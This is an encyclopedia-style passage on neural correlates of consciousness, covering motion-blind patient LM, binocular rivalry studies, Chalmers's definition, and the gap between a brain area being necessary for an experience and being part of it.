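# Neural correlates of consciousness and the inference from necessity to constitution

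## What a neural correlate of consciousness is

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is, roughly, the brain activity that goes with a particular experience, such as seeing a face or feeling a pain. On the standard definition, it is the smallest set of neural events that together suffice for the experience. Neuroscientists have looked for such correlates in earnest since about 1990, mostly in vision. They record from the brain, stimulate it, and study people who have lost some part of their experience through injury. Philosophers have asked what would qualify as a correlate and what would follow from finding one.

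In May 1980 a neurologist in Munich referred a 43-year-old woman, known in the literature as LM, to the psychologist Josef Zihl. She had suffered a haemorrhage on both sides of the brain nineteen months earlier, and she complained that she could no longer see anything move. Zihl and Heywood (2015), in *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision*, describe how fluids looked frozen to her, "like a glacier", which made it hard to pour tea. She saw people and cars in one place and then in another, but did not see them move between the two. Her colour vision, acuity and recognition of objects and faces were normal on formal testing. She could still see some slow movement, but she could not reliably judge where a moving target would be at speeds above about six degrees of visual angle per second.

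LM's damage included the region around the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5), a part of the visual cortex whose cells respond to moving things and mostly respond best to one direction of movement. Monkeys without this area show closely similar impairments. But LM's damage also extended well beyond MT, as *Area V5*, a 2015 review of the region, points out. Her case therefore shows that a brain like hers needs some of the tissue she lost to see fast movement, but not what that tissue contributed. Activity there might be part of the experience of seeing movement, or it might only help to cause it, and the damage would have abolished the experience either way.

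LM could still work out that a car had moved, because it now stood somewhere else, but she had lost the experience of seeing it move. Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel. In *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, Block (2005) identifies phenomenal content as whatever differs between an experience of red and one of green.

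Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, distinguishes several targets for a search for correlates. One is being conscious at all, as opposed to being unconscious. Another is a global state, or "background state" in Chalmers's terms, which is an overall condition such as wakefulness, dreaming or hypnosis. Most work, however, concerns contents, the particular things a person experiences, such as a horizontal line, a face or a sound. LM lost one kind of content but remained awake and conscious. The neural machinery may differ from target to target. Chalmers thought it plausible that global states depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and on its exchanges with the cortex, while contents depend on processes in the cortex itself.

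### Holding the stimulus still

To find the correlate of a content, researchers use the contrastive method, which compares the brain when a subject has the experience with the brain when the subject lacks it. In ordinary seeing, this comparison reveals little because nearly everything changes together. When a face comes into view, the retina responds, then the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, then a series of later areas. Any of these responses would pass as a correlate. The informative comparisons keep the stimulus the same and let the experience vary.

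In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows one picture to the left eye and a different one to the right. Observers see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, with occasional patchy mixtures in between. Charles Wheatstone, the inventor of the stereoscope, noticed the effect in 1838 with a pair of letters. Because the percept switches while the pictures stay the same, neural activity that switches with the percept is a better candidate for a correlate than activity that does not change.

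Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues used binocular rivalry to find out which cells in a monkey's visual cortex follow the stimulus and which follow the percept. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), Leopold and Logothetis reported recordings from 101 neurons in two monkeys that pressed levers to indicate which of two gratings they saw. The experimenters checked in three ways that the monkeys were not pressing levers at random. In some trials both eyes received the same grating, so there was a correct answer, and the monkeys scored above 95%. The durations of the monkeys' percepts had the same distribution as those of humans. When the experimenters raised the contrast in one eye, the monkeys' reports shifted as human reports do.

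In V1 and its neighbour V2, which the recordings could not clearly separate, only 6 of 33 cells changed their firing with the reported percept. In V4, a later area, 26 of 68 did, and some of those fired more when the monkey was not seeing their preferred grating. Logothetis (1998) reports in *Single units and conscious vision* that about 90% of cells followed the percept in the inferior temporal cortex, where cells respond to whole objects and faces. A cell that preferred a face in profile fired while the monkey reported the face and fell quiet when the monkey reported the competing sunburst pattern, although both pictures were present the whole time.

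Chalmers took these results to suggest that V1 is unlikely to contain the correlate of what a subject sees, and that the inferior temporal cortex is a natural candidate, or at least the earliest stage at which to look. Logothetis left open whether the few early cells that did follow the percept mediate it or merely reflect a selection that takes place in higher areas.

Later work has made the division less sharp. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* (2019) notes that blood-flow signals in human V1 vary with the percept. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* (2023) lists similar signals even in the thalamic relay between the eye and V1, where single-cell recordings in monkeys have found no such variation. At the other end of the pathway, Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, recorded from face-selective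 cells in monkeys that had never learned to report a percept. They inferred what the animal saw from which of two fixation spots it followed, and found that the cells carried information about both the visible and the suppressed picture. An area whose activity mostly follows the percept can therefore also represent things the subject does not see.

Comparable recordings from people are recent. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded from four neurosurgical patients in a region that processes shapes and objects. During rivalry, the activity mostly matched the picture the patient reported. A decoder applied to that activity began to favour the new picture about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported the change. The patients may have been slow to report, or the activity may have preceded the new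 experience, and the contrast alone does not show which.

### The definition

Researchers usually date the modern search to 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed oscillations of around 40 hertz in the cerebral cortex as the correlate. A decade later Chalmers listed about a dozen other candidates, including small nuclei in the thalamus, loops of activity between thalamus and cortex, certain neurochemical levels, and the inferior temporal neurons of the rivalry experiments. The candidates were of different kinds, and it was unclear what would make any of them the right one. Even so, the strategy of collecting correlates first and theorising afterwards dominated the field for thirty years, according to *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* (Lepauvre and Melloni, 2021).

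Chalmers set out to define what researchers were looking for, and Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, call his definition the most influential to date. It concerns a neural system N and a mapping f that pairs each relevant state n of N with a state of consciousness f(n). N is a neural correlate of consciousness if, under conditions C, N's being in state n is sufficient for the subject's being in state f(n), and if no proper part of N would also be sufficient.

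Under this mapping, a correlate is a system with many states, each of which goes with a different experience. Any consistent pairing is enough for global states, but for contents Chalmers also requires that what the neural system represents match what the subject experiences. For example, cells tuned to horizontal lines should be active when the subject sees horizontal lines, which is why the rivalry experimenters first established what each cell responded to. This match lets researchers make predictions about experiences nobody has yet tested, which an arbitrary pairing would not.

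"Sufficient" means that whenever the system is in the state, the subject has the experience. Because this claim covers a range of cases, observing the state and the experience together once cannot establish it. The state is sufficient by natural law rather than by logic. Owen and Guta point out that if a neural state were logically sufficient for an experience, researchers could in principle deduce the experience from the definition of the state, without experiments.

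Chalmers considered requiring necessity as well and decided against it. Suppose that a brain contains two systems, that activity in either is enough for pain, and that the two are not always active together. Both seem to be correlates, yet neither is necessary, since pain can occur without it. Owen and Guta give the case of a person who loses the group of neurons that correlates with seeing a face, and whose face perception then correlates with a different group. Whether human brains can do this should be settled by experiment, not by defining correlates as necessary. A brain also needs a beating heart, so showing that it needs certain tissue, as a case like LM's does, does not show that the tissue meets the definition.

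The correlate must be minimal because sufficiency alone is too broad a criterion. The total state of a brain in pain is sufficient for pain, and so is any correlate of pain together with the tissue next to it. A minimal correlate has no part that could be removed while leaving the rest sufficient. Chalmers saw that this requirement causes a problem if many groups of cells in an area carry the same content redundantly. Each small group might suffice alone, and then each would be a correlate while the area as a whole would not. He therefore stipulated that where the states of such groups are wholly correlated with one another, their union is the correlate.

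### Conditions C, and why lesions fall outside them

The definition depends heavily on what the phrase "under conditions C" covers. If it covered every possible case, every candidate proposed so far would fail, because a small piece of brain cut off from everything else would presumably support no experience whatever state it was in. If it covered only normal brains in normal surroundings, too many candidates would qualify, perhaps including the retina. Chalmers therefore widened the range step by step. He included unusual inputs, such as the mismatched pictures used in rivalry, and then limited electrical or magnetic stimulation, because both can separate the activity of areas that normally work together. For example, if an experimenter can produce an experience by stimulating the area just after a candidate in the processing chain while the candidate stays inactive, the candidate is probably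 not the correlate.

Chalmers did not require the correlation between a neural system and an experience to hold after a lesion. Suppose N is the correlate of some experience in a healthy brain, and a surgeon damages an area just downstream, so that N's signals no longer reach the rest of the brain. N may remain active while the experience disappears. If that disqualified N, almost any candidate would fail, because a similar cut could be found for almost all of them. The downstream area might only enable N to play its part. A lesion also alters the brain's architecture, which may change which system is the correlate. Chalmers called lesion studies "methodologically dangerous" and thought that no one should draw direct conclusions from them about where a correlate is located.

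The same reasoning applies to LM, although he did not discuss her. If damage to a merely enabling area can end an experience, we cannot tell from the loss of an experience whether the damage was to the correlate or to something the correlate depended on.

Chalmers distrusted evidence from brain damage but did not reject all of it. Patients with damage to the ventral visual pathway, which runs towards the temporal lobe, can lose conscious perception of shape and still post an envelope through a slot they cannot identify. Patients with damage to the dorsal pathway, which runs towards the parietal lobe, show the reverse pattern. Chalmers accepted these cases as suggestive evidence that the ventral pathway is the better correlate of visual experience in normal brains too. He also acknowledged that two linked systems might track experience equally well under every normal input and every stimulation,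 even if only one of them still tracked it after injury. His definition would count both as correlates, and he was prepared to accept that.

A shorter definition has since become standard. In a 2016 review, Koch and colleagues defined NCCs as "the minimum neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious percept". This definition keeps minimality and sufficiency but drops the explicit reference to conditions. On this account, the correlate of the content "face" is the set of neurons that fire whenever a person sees, imagines or dreams a face and are silent otherwise. Researchers tend to expect that activating these neurons artificially will produce the experience and that blocking them will prevent it. The second expectation implies that the neurons are necessary for the experience, which the definition does not require.

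The word "correlate" is weaker than either definition. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, observes that his watch reading five o'clock may correlate with the pub's opening, but he cannot open the pub by turning the watch forward. The word has lasted partly because it is neutral on whether experiences are brain states, so dualists and their opponents can look for the same correlates.

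### Core and total

The face-selective cortex illustrates the problem with sufficiency. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, is a strong candidate for a neural correlate of seeing faces. Mckilliam notes that its activity rises with the experience of faces in binocular rivalry, that damage to it can impair face perception while sparing much else, and that stimulating it in epilepsy patients changes the faces they see. Yet Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) remark in *Explanation in the science of consciousness* that one would not expect an experience of a face if a piece of this area were kept alive in a dish and stimulated with current. This presumption would be hard to test, but almost everyone in the field shares it. If it is right, activity in the face area is sufficient for seeing a face only in an awake person with the rest of the brain in place.

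Chalmers and Block deal with this by distinguishing a total from a core NCC, adapting a distinction from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The total NCC is everything in the brain that the experience requires, and it is sufficient for the experience by itself. The core NCC, as Block puts it, is the part that distinguishes one conscious state from another. The rest of the total NCC consists of enabling conditions. Block's example is seeing motion, the experience LM lost. Besides motion blindness, he cites the activity of MT/V5 when people see movement, the illusory movement produced by magnetic pulses to the area, and the shifts in monkeys' judgements of direction when it is stimulated. He concludes that activity in MT/V5, together with its loops to lower areas, is probably the core NCC of seeing motion. He adds that nobody would think this activity sufficient if it occurred in a bottle.

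Klein and colleagues doubt that the distinction between the core and its enabling conditions can serve this purpose. If an enabling condition merely causes the core to become active, then the active core would be enough for the experience, and a face area switched on in a dish would produce it after all. Alternatively, the rest of the brain might work together with the core, as oxygen works together with the striking of a match to make a fire. That reading fits what Chalmers and Block say about isolated tissue, but it implies that the rest of the brain contributes no less to the experience than the core does. Calling one part the core may then be useful for explanation without marking any deeper difference between the parts.

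Klein and colleagues argue that the distinction is really about specificity. Some neural activity differs between seeing a face and seeing a house, and some is common to both. Contrasting the two experiences cancels out whatever they share, including anything that both need in order to be conscious at all. The method therefore finds only the core, which is not sufficient, although the definition requires sufficiency. Klein and colleagues propose dropping the definition and looking for difference-makers, variables that change experience when one intervenes on them.

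Mckilliam adds that the label "enabling conditions" hides the question that now divides the field. The face area can represent a face whether or not the person is conscious of it, so something else must make the difference, and theories differ on what it is. Koch and colleagues identify the correlate of being conscious at all with the union of all possible content-specific correlates. Mckilliam replies that if no content-specific correlate is sufficient on its own, there is no reason to think that all of them together would be. Klein and colleagues object that if any such formula holds, it should refer instead to what all the content-specific correlates have in common.

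## What it means to be necessary for, to cause and to constitute an experience

LM's injury left open whether the activity she lost had been part of her experience of movement or only one of its causes. A match flame helps to distinguish these possibilities. Striking a match causes, or brings about, the flame. The striking is over by the time the flame burns steadily, and it is not strictly necessary, because a lighter would also have lit the match. X is necessary for Y in given circumstances if Y does not occur in those circumstances without X. Oxygen is necessary for a match to burn in air, since a match in a sealed jar goes out once it has used up enough of the oxygen. But not every flame needs oxygen, because hydrogen can burn in chlorine without it.

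To constitute a thing is to be what it consists in while it lasts. A flame is a zone of hot gas in which fuel reacts with oxygen, so the fuel and oxygen molecules reacting at any moment are part of what constitutes it. The rest of the oxygen in the jar is not, although the flame will soon die without it. Water is the simplest case, because the H2O molecules in a glass are the water rather than a cause of it.

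Causes usually come before their effects, whereas constituents are present for as long as the thing they constitute. As Kriegel observes in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, striking a match precedes its lighting, but the presence of H2O does not precede the presence of water. Some philosophers deny that causes must come first. Even if they must, timing distinguishes causes from constituents only in some cases. Neural activity that ends before an experience starts cannot constitute it. Activity that lasts as long as the experience might constitute it, but might instead be a standing cause, like the beating of the heart.

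### Four strengths of necessity

The claim that some neural activity is necessary for an experience is stronger the more systems it covers. It may cover only one particular brain in its present condition, every normal adult human brain, every animal, or every possible system, including machines.

Lesion and inhibition studies provide direct evidence only about the brain studied and normal human brains, so they establish at most a local necessity. LM's case shows what her brain needed at the time of testing. To generalise to normal adults, researchers need to study more patients or briefly suppress the same region in healthy volunteers, and they need grounds for thinking that these brains are organised alike. A claim about one brain can also stop being true if other cells take over the function of those the patient lost. Studying more human patients cannot show whether an octopus or a machine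 would need the same activity.

The phrase "every possible system" is ambiguous too, because necessity, like sufficiency, can hold by logic or by natural law. Owen and Guta also consider metaphysical necessity, which would hold whatever the laws of nature were, though philosophers disagree on whether it is a distinct kind. A claim about every possible system may therefore cover only the systems that the actual laws allow, or also those that could have existed under different laws. Experiments all take place under the actual laws, so they cannot test the broader claim directly.

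### Constitution, identity, realization and supervenience

Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, uses "constitution" broadly, as one of several names for the neural basis, mechanism or substrate of consciousness. Metaphysicians distinguish narrower relations within this broad notion, though not always in the same way. Keaton (2015), in *Constitution, realization and identity*, says that philosophers disagree about how to understand constitution, and even more about realization.

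Identity is the closest of these relations. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, for example, are the same man. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, find the thesis that psychological states are identical with brain states as far back as Lucretius, but trace its modern prominence to articles by U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s. The thesis has two versions, type identity and token identity. A type is a kind, such as pain, and a token is a particular instance, such as the pain in someone's hip this morning. According to type identity, pain is a certain kind of neural state, while token identity holds only that each particular pain is some neural event, and pains need not all be neural events of one kind.

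Constitution in the narrower sense relates things that are not identical. The stock example is a statue and its clay: if someone squashes the statue, the clay remains. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has worked out a version for mental states, which Melnyk examines in *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism*. On Pereboom's definition, x materially constitutes y at a time t if and only if

- y is made up of x at t, and at some level the two have the same parts;
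- necessarily, if x exists at t, then y exists at t and stands in that relation to x;
- possibly, y exists at t without standing in that relation to x.

So x is sufficient for y, but y could have existed without x. Pereboom has to add that no basic law of nature makes the mental emerge from the physical, since such a law might otherwise be the source of the necessity in the second condition. Melnyk criticises this requirement as tacked on and notes that the definition leaves "made up of" unanalysed.

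Some philosophers reject the narrower notion. *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* compares particular mental states to statues but defends the view that constitution is identity. Polák and Marvan (2018) think the comparison with statues is misleading. In *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, they argue that a change in a neural pattern would alter or end both the neural state and the experience, whereas clay survives the reshaping that destroys a statue. This objection counts against the clay analogy more than against Pereboom's definition, which does not allow x to exist without y.

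Realization concerns roles. Something is a clock if it keeps time, whether it uses a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Melnyk, who prefers realization to constitution, holds roughly that being in a mental state of a given type is just being in some state or other that plays a certain role. On this account, a physical state realizes the mental state if, given the physical laws and the surrounding circumstances, states of its type play that role. This allows for multiple realizability, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains as the possibility that tokens of one type have realizers of two or more distinct types. Many dualists deny that any role captures what it is like to feel pain.

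Supervenience is a pattern of variation in which "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* puts it. In its example, a forger copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in colour and shape, because these supervene on the arrangement of molecules, but it is still not by El Greco. The pattern does not explain why it holds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that supervenience might only indicate that one thing determines another, rather than being the determining relation itself.

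Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, use supervenience to separate materialists from dualists. If experiences supervene metaphysically on neural states, no possible being could have the same neural states as us but different experiences. If they supervene only by natural law, such a being is possible, though the laws of our world rule it out. Kozuch and Kriegel suggest that constitution might explain metaphysical supervenience, as causation might explain supervenience by natural law.

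### Explaining a perfect correlation

Suppose researchers found a neural state that occurred whenever people had a certain experience and at no other time. Kriegel considers several familiar correlations that might serve as models for this correlation. Matches light when people strike them, and the best explanation is that striking them causes them to light. Tucson, Arizona, has very dry air and many residents with asthma, because people who already had asthma moved there. Shoplifting goes with breaking the law because shoplifting is breaking the law.

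A neural state might cause the experience, be identical with it or realize it, or a basic law of nature might link the two without further explanation. The causal and basic-law explanations often go together, since Kozuch and Kriegel think it plausible to read the dualist's basic laws as causal laws. Kriegel's own list also allows for the experience causing or constituting the neural state, and for some third thing causing or constituting both.

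Polák and Marvan argue that a materialist cannot accept the causal explanation. A cause and its effect are distinct, so if a neural state causes an experience, the experience is something else. The materialist must then either find a further physical process that implements the experience or admit that the experience is not physical. But that further process would be the correlate researchers were looking for, and the original neural state would be only an earlier cause. The firing of C-fibres, philosophers' favourite example of a correlate, is one such earlier cause. C-fibres are sensory nerve fibres that run to the spinal cord, so they help to cause some pains from outside the brain. Polák and Marvan identify the true correlate as activity in a system that probably includes parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex.

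Kozuch and Kriegel, using terms from Jakob Hohwy and Tim Bayne, call the relations between successive neural events horizontal and the relation between a neural event and the accompanying experience vertical. They hold that causation is horizontal only, and that identity is the best account of the vertical relation. Their argument assumes materialism, so it gives a dualist no reason to abandon the causal explanation. It may not persuade every scientist either, because, as Kozuch and Kriegel observe, scientists tend to count as physical anything that fits into the ordinary web of causal laws. By that standard, an experience could be physical without being a brain state.

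### Whether evidence could decide

Kriegel considers two signs that usually separate causation from constitution and doubts that either would work here, though he is not entirely persuaded by his own argument. One sign is a delay between cause and effect. Suppose that a neural state N1 regularly leads to another, N2, and that the experience occurs at the same moment as N2. The experience then correlates with both states, so a materialist can say that N2 constitutes it and a dualist can say that N1 causes it.

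Better instruments would not solve the problem. To find out when an experience began, researchers must ultimately rely on the subject's introspection, which takes time. To subtract that time, they would need to know exactly when the introspective state arose. But introspective states are conscious too, so researchers would first need to know whether the underlying neural state causes or constitutes the introspective state, which is the question they set out to answer.

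The other sign is a mechanism. Striking a match lights it through a chain of smaller chemical steps, whereas no steps lie between H2O and water. Intermediate steps between a neural state and an experience would therefore suggest that the state causes the experience. But dualists such as Chalmers treat experience as a fundamental feature of the world, and causation at the fundamental level has no smaller steps, so both they and materialists would expect researchers to find no intermediate steps.

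Experimenters can still eliminate candidates despite these arguments. Kozuch and Kriegel describe recordings that Semir Zeki made in the primary visual cortex of monkeys looking at patches of colour under red light. A tan patch still looks tan to people in that light, and presumably to monkeys, but cells that prefer red fired more. If the basis of an experience must match it in content, those cells are not the basis of the experience of tan. Such results narrow down where the correlate is, but they do not show how it relates to the experience. The two questions are not entirely separate, because in the case of N1 and N2 a materialist and a dualist could agree on every recording and still name different states as the correlate.

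If the rival explanations predict the same data, we have to choose between them on other grounds. Polger (2011), in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, attributes to Smart the view that metaphysical theories of mind make no competing predictions and should be judged on virtues such as simplicity and parsimony. Identity is the most parsimonious, since it posits one thing where causation posits two. But identity is also the strongest claim, as Kozuch and Kriegel point out, so a preference for modest hypotheses favours causation.

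Kriegel doubts that parsimony is evidence of truth in the debate between materialists and dualists. Biologists can reasonably infer that humans and monkeys inherited their tailbones from a common ancestor, because one origin is more probable than two. These hypotheses differ only in the number of origins. Materialists and dualists disagree about what kinds of thing exist, and it is much less clear why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable. Keaton draws out different empirical implications for constitution, realization and identity, so philosophers also disagree about whether the data are neutral between such views.

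### Whether constituents must be necessary

If a type of experience is identical with a type of neural state, the neural state is necessary for the experience in any possible system, since nothing can occur without itself. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, define the constituents of consciousness as neural or physical states identical with it, and therefore both necessary and sufficient for it, as H2O is for water. They acknowledge that this is a strong requirement. Water can't be made without hydrogen and oxygen, but different biological structures can often perform the same function, which biologists call degeneracy. They give degeneracy as the reason researchers have looked for correlates, which need only be sufficient, and not for constituents.

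A claim about a particular experience implies less. Suppose someone's present headache consists of certain neural events. On Pereboom's view, as Ball explains in *Critical Notice*, the physical events necessitate the mental one, but the mental one doesn't necessitate them, so the headache might have consisted of other events. Similarly, a flame consists at each moment of certain molecules reacting, but it would have been the same flame if a draught had brought it different molecules.

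Under token identity, a particular headache is identical with a particular neural event. If identities hold necessarily, as Kozuch and Kriegel think they almost certainly do, that headache could not have occurred without that event. But another headache that felt just the same might be a neural event of a different kind.

Miller allows constituents that are not necessary. He calls neural activity "redundantly constitutive" if it is part of what an experience consists in but the experience would survive its removal. The apparent conflict with Michel and Lau's definition may arise because the two accounts apply to different things. Michel and Lau define the whole state that consciousness is identical with, whereas Miller asks which neural activities belong to the whole. If an experience is identical with the firing of at least half the cells in some population, that state is necessary for the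 experience, although no single cell is.

Polák and Marvan defend type identity similarly. They hold that a neural type can vary somewhat between people, and even change location after a lesion, while remaining the same type. They also doubt that the standard examples of multiple realization involve the same mental state. In one experiment, researchers rerouted nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The animals adapted but discriminated less well than normal ferrets, so Polák and Marvan deny that the auditory cortex supported the same visual experience as the visual cortex normally does. But the more variation a type allows, the less an identity claim reveals about which tissue an experience needs.

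If a kind of experience is identical to a kind of neural process, the experience requires a process of that kind, but not the particular tissue that a lesion destroys. If an experience survives the loss of an area, activity there may have been redundant, or the same kind of process may now take place elsewhere. Its survival refutes the identity only if no process of that kind remains.

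## Why being needed does not prove being part of the experience

Researchers who conclude from a lesion that some neural activity is part of an experience rely on an argument they seldom spell out. Let E be a kind of experience, such as seeing movement, and let R be the activity of a group of neurons.

1. Disabling R abolishes E.
2. Whatever E cannot do without is part of E.
3. Therefore R is part of E.

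The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Experiments can test the premise that disabling R abolishes E, but they rarely establish it, because damage is seldom confined to one group of neurons and experimenters usually observe only that the subject stops reporting E. Even where disabling R does abolish E, the argument fails, because it also assumes that whatever an experience needs is part of it, which is false.

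The beating heart is the clearest example of something an experience needs but does not include. Seeing movement depends on it only as a background condition, which must hold for the relevant process to work at all. Activity in the optic nerves is instead a prerequisite. Cutting the nerves ends a person's sight of the room, but they only carry signals towards whatever activity the seeing consists in.

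A defender of the argument could limit the premise to brain activity that changes with the experience while the stimulus stays the same. That excludes the heart and the optic nerves, but it still includes too much. In binocular rivalry, neurons that respond to one picture inhibit those that respond to the other. The neurons for the visible picture gradually adapt, their inhibition weakens, and the hidden picture breaks through. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, point out that this inhibition differs between seeing a picture and not seeing it, and helps to determine which picture the observer sees, but they deny that it is part of the processes that suffice for the experience.

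Some experimenters decline to draw the inference for this reason. In 2006 Beck, Muggleton, Walsh and Lavie applied repeated magnetic pulses to the parietal cortex of people watching for changes in a display. The participants noticed fewer changes and took longer to respond to them. De Graaf and Sack recount in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (2014) that Beck's group suggested parietal functions such as attention and short-term visual memory may be prerequisites of awareness, and explicitly said they were not locating consciousness in the parietal cortex.

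### When an experience survives

Researchers use the reverse argument to exclude candidates.

1. E survives when R is disabled.
2. Whatever E can do without is no part of E.
3. Therefore R is no part of E.

Aru and colleagues apply this reasoning to the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe that is important for memory. Neurons there fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and otherwise stay silent, so researchers can tell from the firing alone whether the patient recognised it. Yet people who have lost the region still perceive the world from moment to moment, although they form no lasting memory of it. Aru and colleagues conclude that these neurons' activity is a consequence of the experience and reflects the storing of a memory.

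The conclusion is plausible, partly because neuroscientists already have good evidence about what the region does. The survival of perception alone would not establish it. A rope still holds after someone cuts one strand, but that strand was part of the rope and carried some of the load. Similarly, R may be what Miller calls "redundantly constitutive", meaning that it is part of the experience even though the experience can occur without it. Because of this possibility, we cannot assume that whatever an experience can do without is not part of it.

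Compensation also defeats the inference. Months after an injury, a patient may have an experience because other tissue has taken over the function of the tissue that died. The dead tissue may have been indispensable at the time of the injury, like the lost face neurons in Owen and Guta's example. Testing the patient this late shows what the reorganised brain needs, but not what the experience consisted in before the injury.

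Researchers can reduce this problem by briefly disrupting a region in healthy people, usually with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces a current in the tissue below. Aru and colleagues note that, unlike lesions, TMS lets researchers compare the same person with the pulses on and off, target several regions at chosen times, and disrupt activity too briefly for the brain to reorganise itself profoundly. TMS does not help with redundancy, though, because a second population of neurons that is already active does not need time to take over.

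It can also be hard to establish that the experience survived unchanged. A coarse test may miss a slight loss. Patients with prefrontal damage had a higher threshold for seeing a target when a second image quickly followed and masked it, although early lesion studies had seemed to show that conscious vision does not need the prefrontal cortex. A TMS pulse may also have had no effect on the tissue. Aru and colleagues therefore want evidence that the same pulses changed something else. One study met this condition using figures that can be seen in two ways. Pulses over the frontal cortex altered people's ability to switch between the two views at will, but did not affect spontaneous switches.

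### Prerequisites, substrates and consequences

With the contrastive method, researchers find every neural event that differs between seeing a stimulus and missing it. In 2012 two groups, Aru and colleagues and a group including de Graaf and Sack, independently divided these events into three kinds. Prerequisites come before the experience and help bring it about. Substrates correspond directly to the experience. Consequences follow from it, as when someone stores what they saw in memory or prepares to report it.

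De Graaf and Sack distinguish the substrates, prerequisites and consequences of an experience by what each contributes in the experiment at hand. The substrates are necessary and sufficient for the experience, the prerequisites are necessary but not sufficient, and the consequences are neither. If the substrates arose without the usual prerequisites, in a dream for instance, the experience would be the same. Aru and colleagues don't require any particular prerequisite to be necessary, since attention may bring a faint stimulus to consciousness on one occasion and expectation may do so on another.

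A substrate in this sense need not be a constituent. De Graaf and Sack use the word for the neural events that are identical with the experience if materialism is true, or that directly cause or reflect it if some other view of mind and brain is true. Separating substrates from the other two kinds would therefore not settle the dispute between materialists and dualists, though a materialist would have to separate them before identifying constituents.

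Consciousness has many consequences if it does anything at all. If people can plan, remember or reason about something only after perceiving it consciously, the brain activity behind those processes will appear in every comparison between seen and unseen stimuli. Some consequences accompany any experience, while others are specific to one content or even one person. De Graaf and Sack give the example of someone for whom pictures of beaches always bring back memories of a long-lost friend. The activity underlying those memories would correlate with seeing a beach, but only in that person.

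Some prerequisites also precede every experience, while others precede only particular ones. Researchers can identify the general ones by testing many different contents of experience and looking for what stays the same. The specific ones are much harder to distinguish from substrates. For example, a picture of a face sets off a particular series of steps in early visual areas, and these steps may occur whenever, and only when, the person goes on to see that face.

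Timing settles the extreme cases, where brain activity comes before an experience begins or long after a brief stimulus. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can make a person see a brief flash, called a phosphene. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which the chance of a phosphene depended on the phase, before the pulse, of the brain's alpha rhythm, a wave of about ten cycles per second. Phosphenes were 15% more likely at one phase than at the opposite phase. The phase before the pulse cannot have been part of the experience, because the experience had not yet begun. By contrast, activity that first appears two seconds after a 30-millisecond stimulus is probably a consequence of the experience.

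Timing is a much poorer guide in the first half-second after the stimulus, when most of the disputed activity occurs. This is because a prerequisite may stay active during the experience it helped to produce, and a consequence may start before the experience ends. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond after about 300 milliseconds, well within the period in which researchers look for the correlate itself.

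Aru and colleagues therefore recommend varying the prerequisites and the consequences while keeping the experience the same. They describe an experiment that Melloni and others published in 2011. People rated how visible a stimulus was against visual noise while the experimenters recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In one condition participants relied on the strength of the stimulus to see it, and in another their expectations helped. In some trials they already held the target in working memory, and in others they had to store it.

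Brain responses to seen and unseen stimuli differed about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, but only when participants had no expectations about it. Aru and colleagues count this early difference as a sign of a prerequisite for the experience. A later wave, the P300, distinguished seen from unseen stimuli only when people had to store the target in memory, which suggests that it is a consequence of the experience. The component most consistently related to seeing the stimulus came at about 200 milliseconds, towards the back of the head.

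This is good evidence that the early and late signals are not essential to the experience, but weaker evidence that the middle one is a substrate, because the method assumes that different routes to an experience share only the substrate. A prerequisite on every route would pass the same test. The method could also discard constituents if the same experience can consist in somewhat different activity on different occasions.

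Brain stimulation can show that an area's activity is not just a consequence of an experience, because disrupting a mere consequence would not abolish the experience. Magnetic pulses to the early visual cortex can stop people from seeing a picture, so de Graaf and Sack conclude that activity there is not merely a consequence of seeing. They add that the result does not show whether the activity is a substrate of seeing or a prerequisite for it.

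Producing an experience artificially can show that some of its usual causes are not necessary. Stimulating the visual cortex can produce a phosphene, a perceived flash of light, without any signal from the eye. This suggests that many of the early steps in ordinary vision, including those below the cortex, are not necessary for visual experience. De Graaf and Sack note that this inference would fail if the stimulated cortex had to send signals back to structures below it. A phosphene also does not show that the stimulated cells are its substrate, because they may only have activated other cells whose activity constituted the experience. In one study, experimenters set the stimulation pulses to a strength that produced a phosphene about half the time. From 160 milliseconds after the pulse, recordings from the back to the front of the head differed between trials with and without a phosphene.

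### Miller's tower of blocks

Miller calls the general difficulty the correlation/constitution distinction problem. He argues that even if neuroscientists had a complete, moment-by-moment description of every neural correlate of a conscious state, they would still not know which correlates constituted it, because a correlate need not be a constituent.

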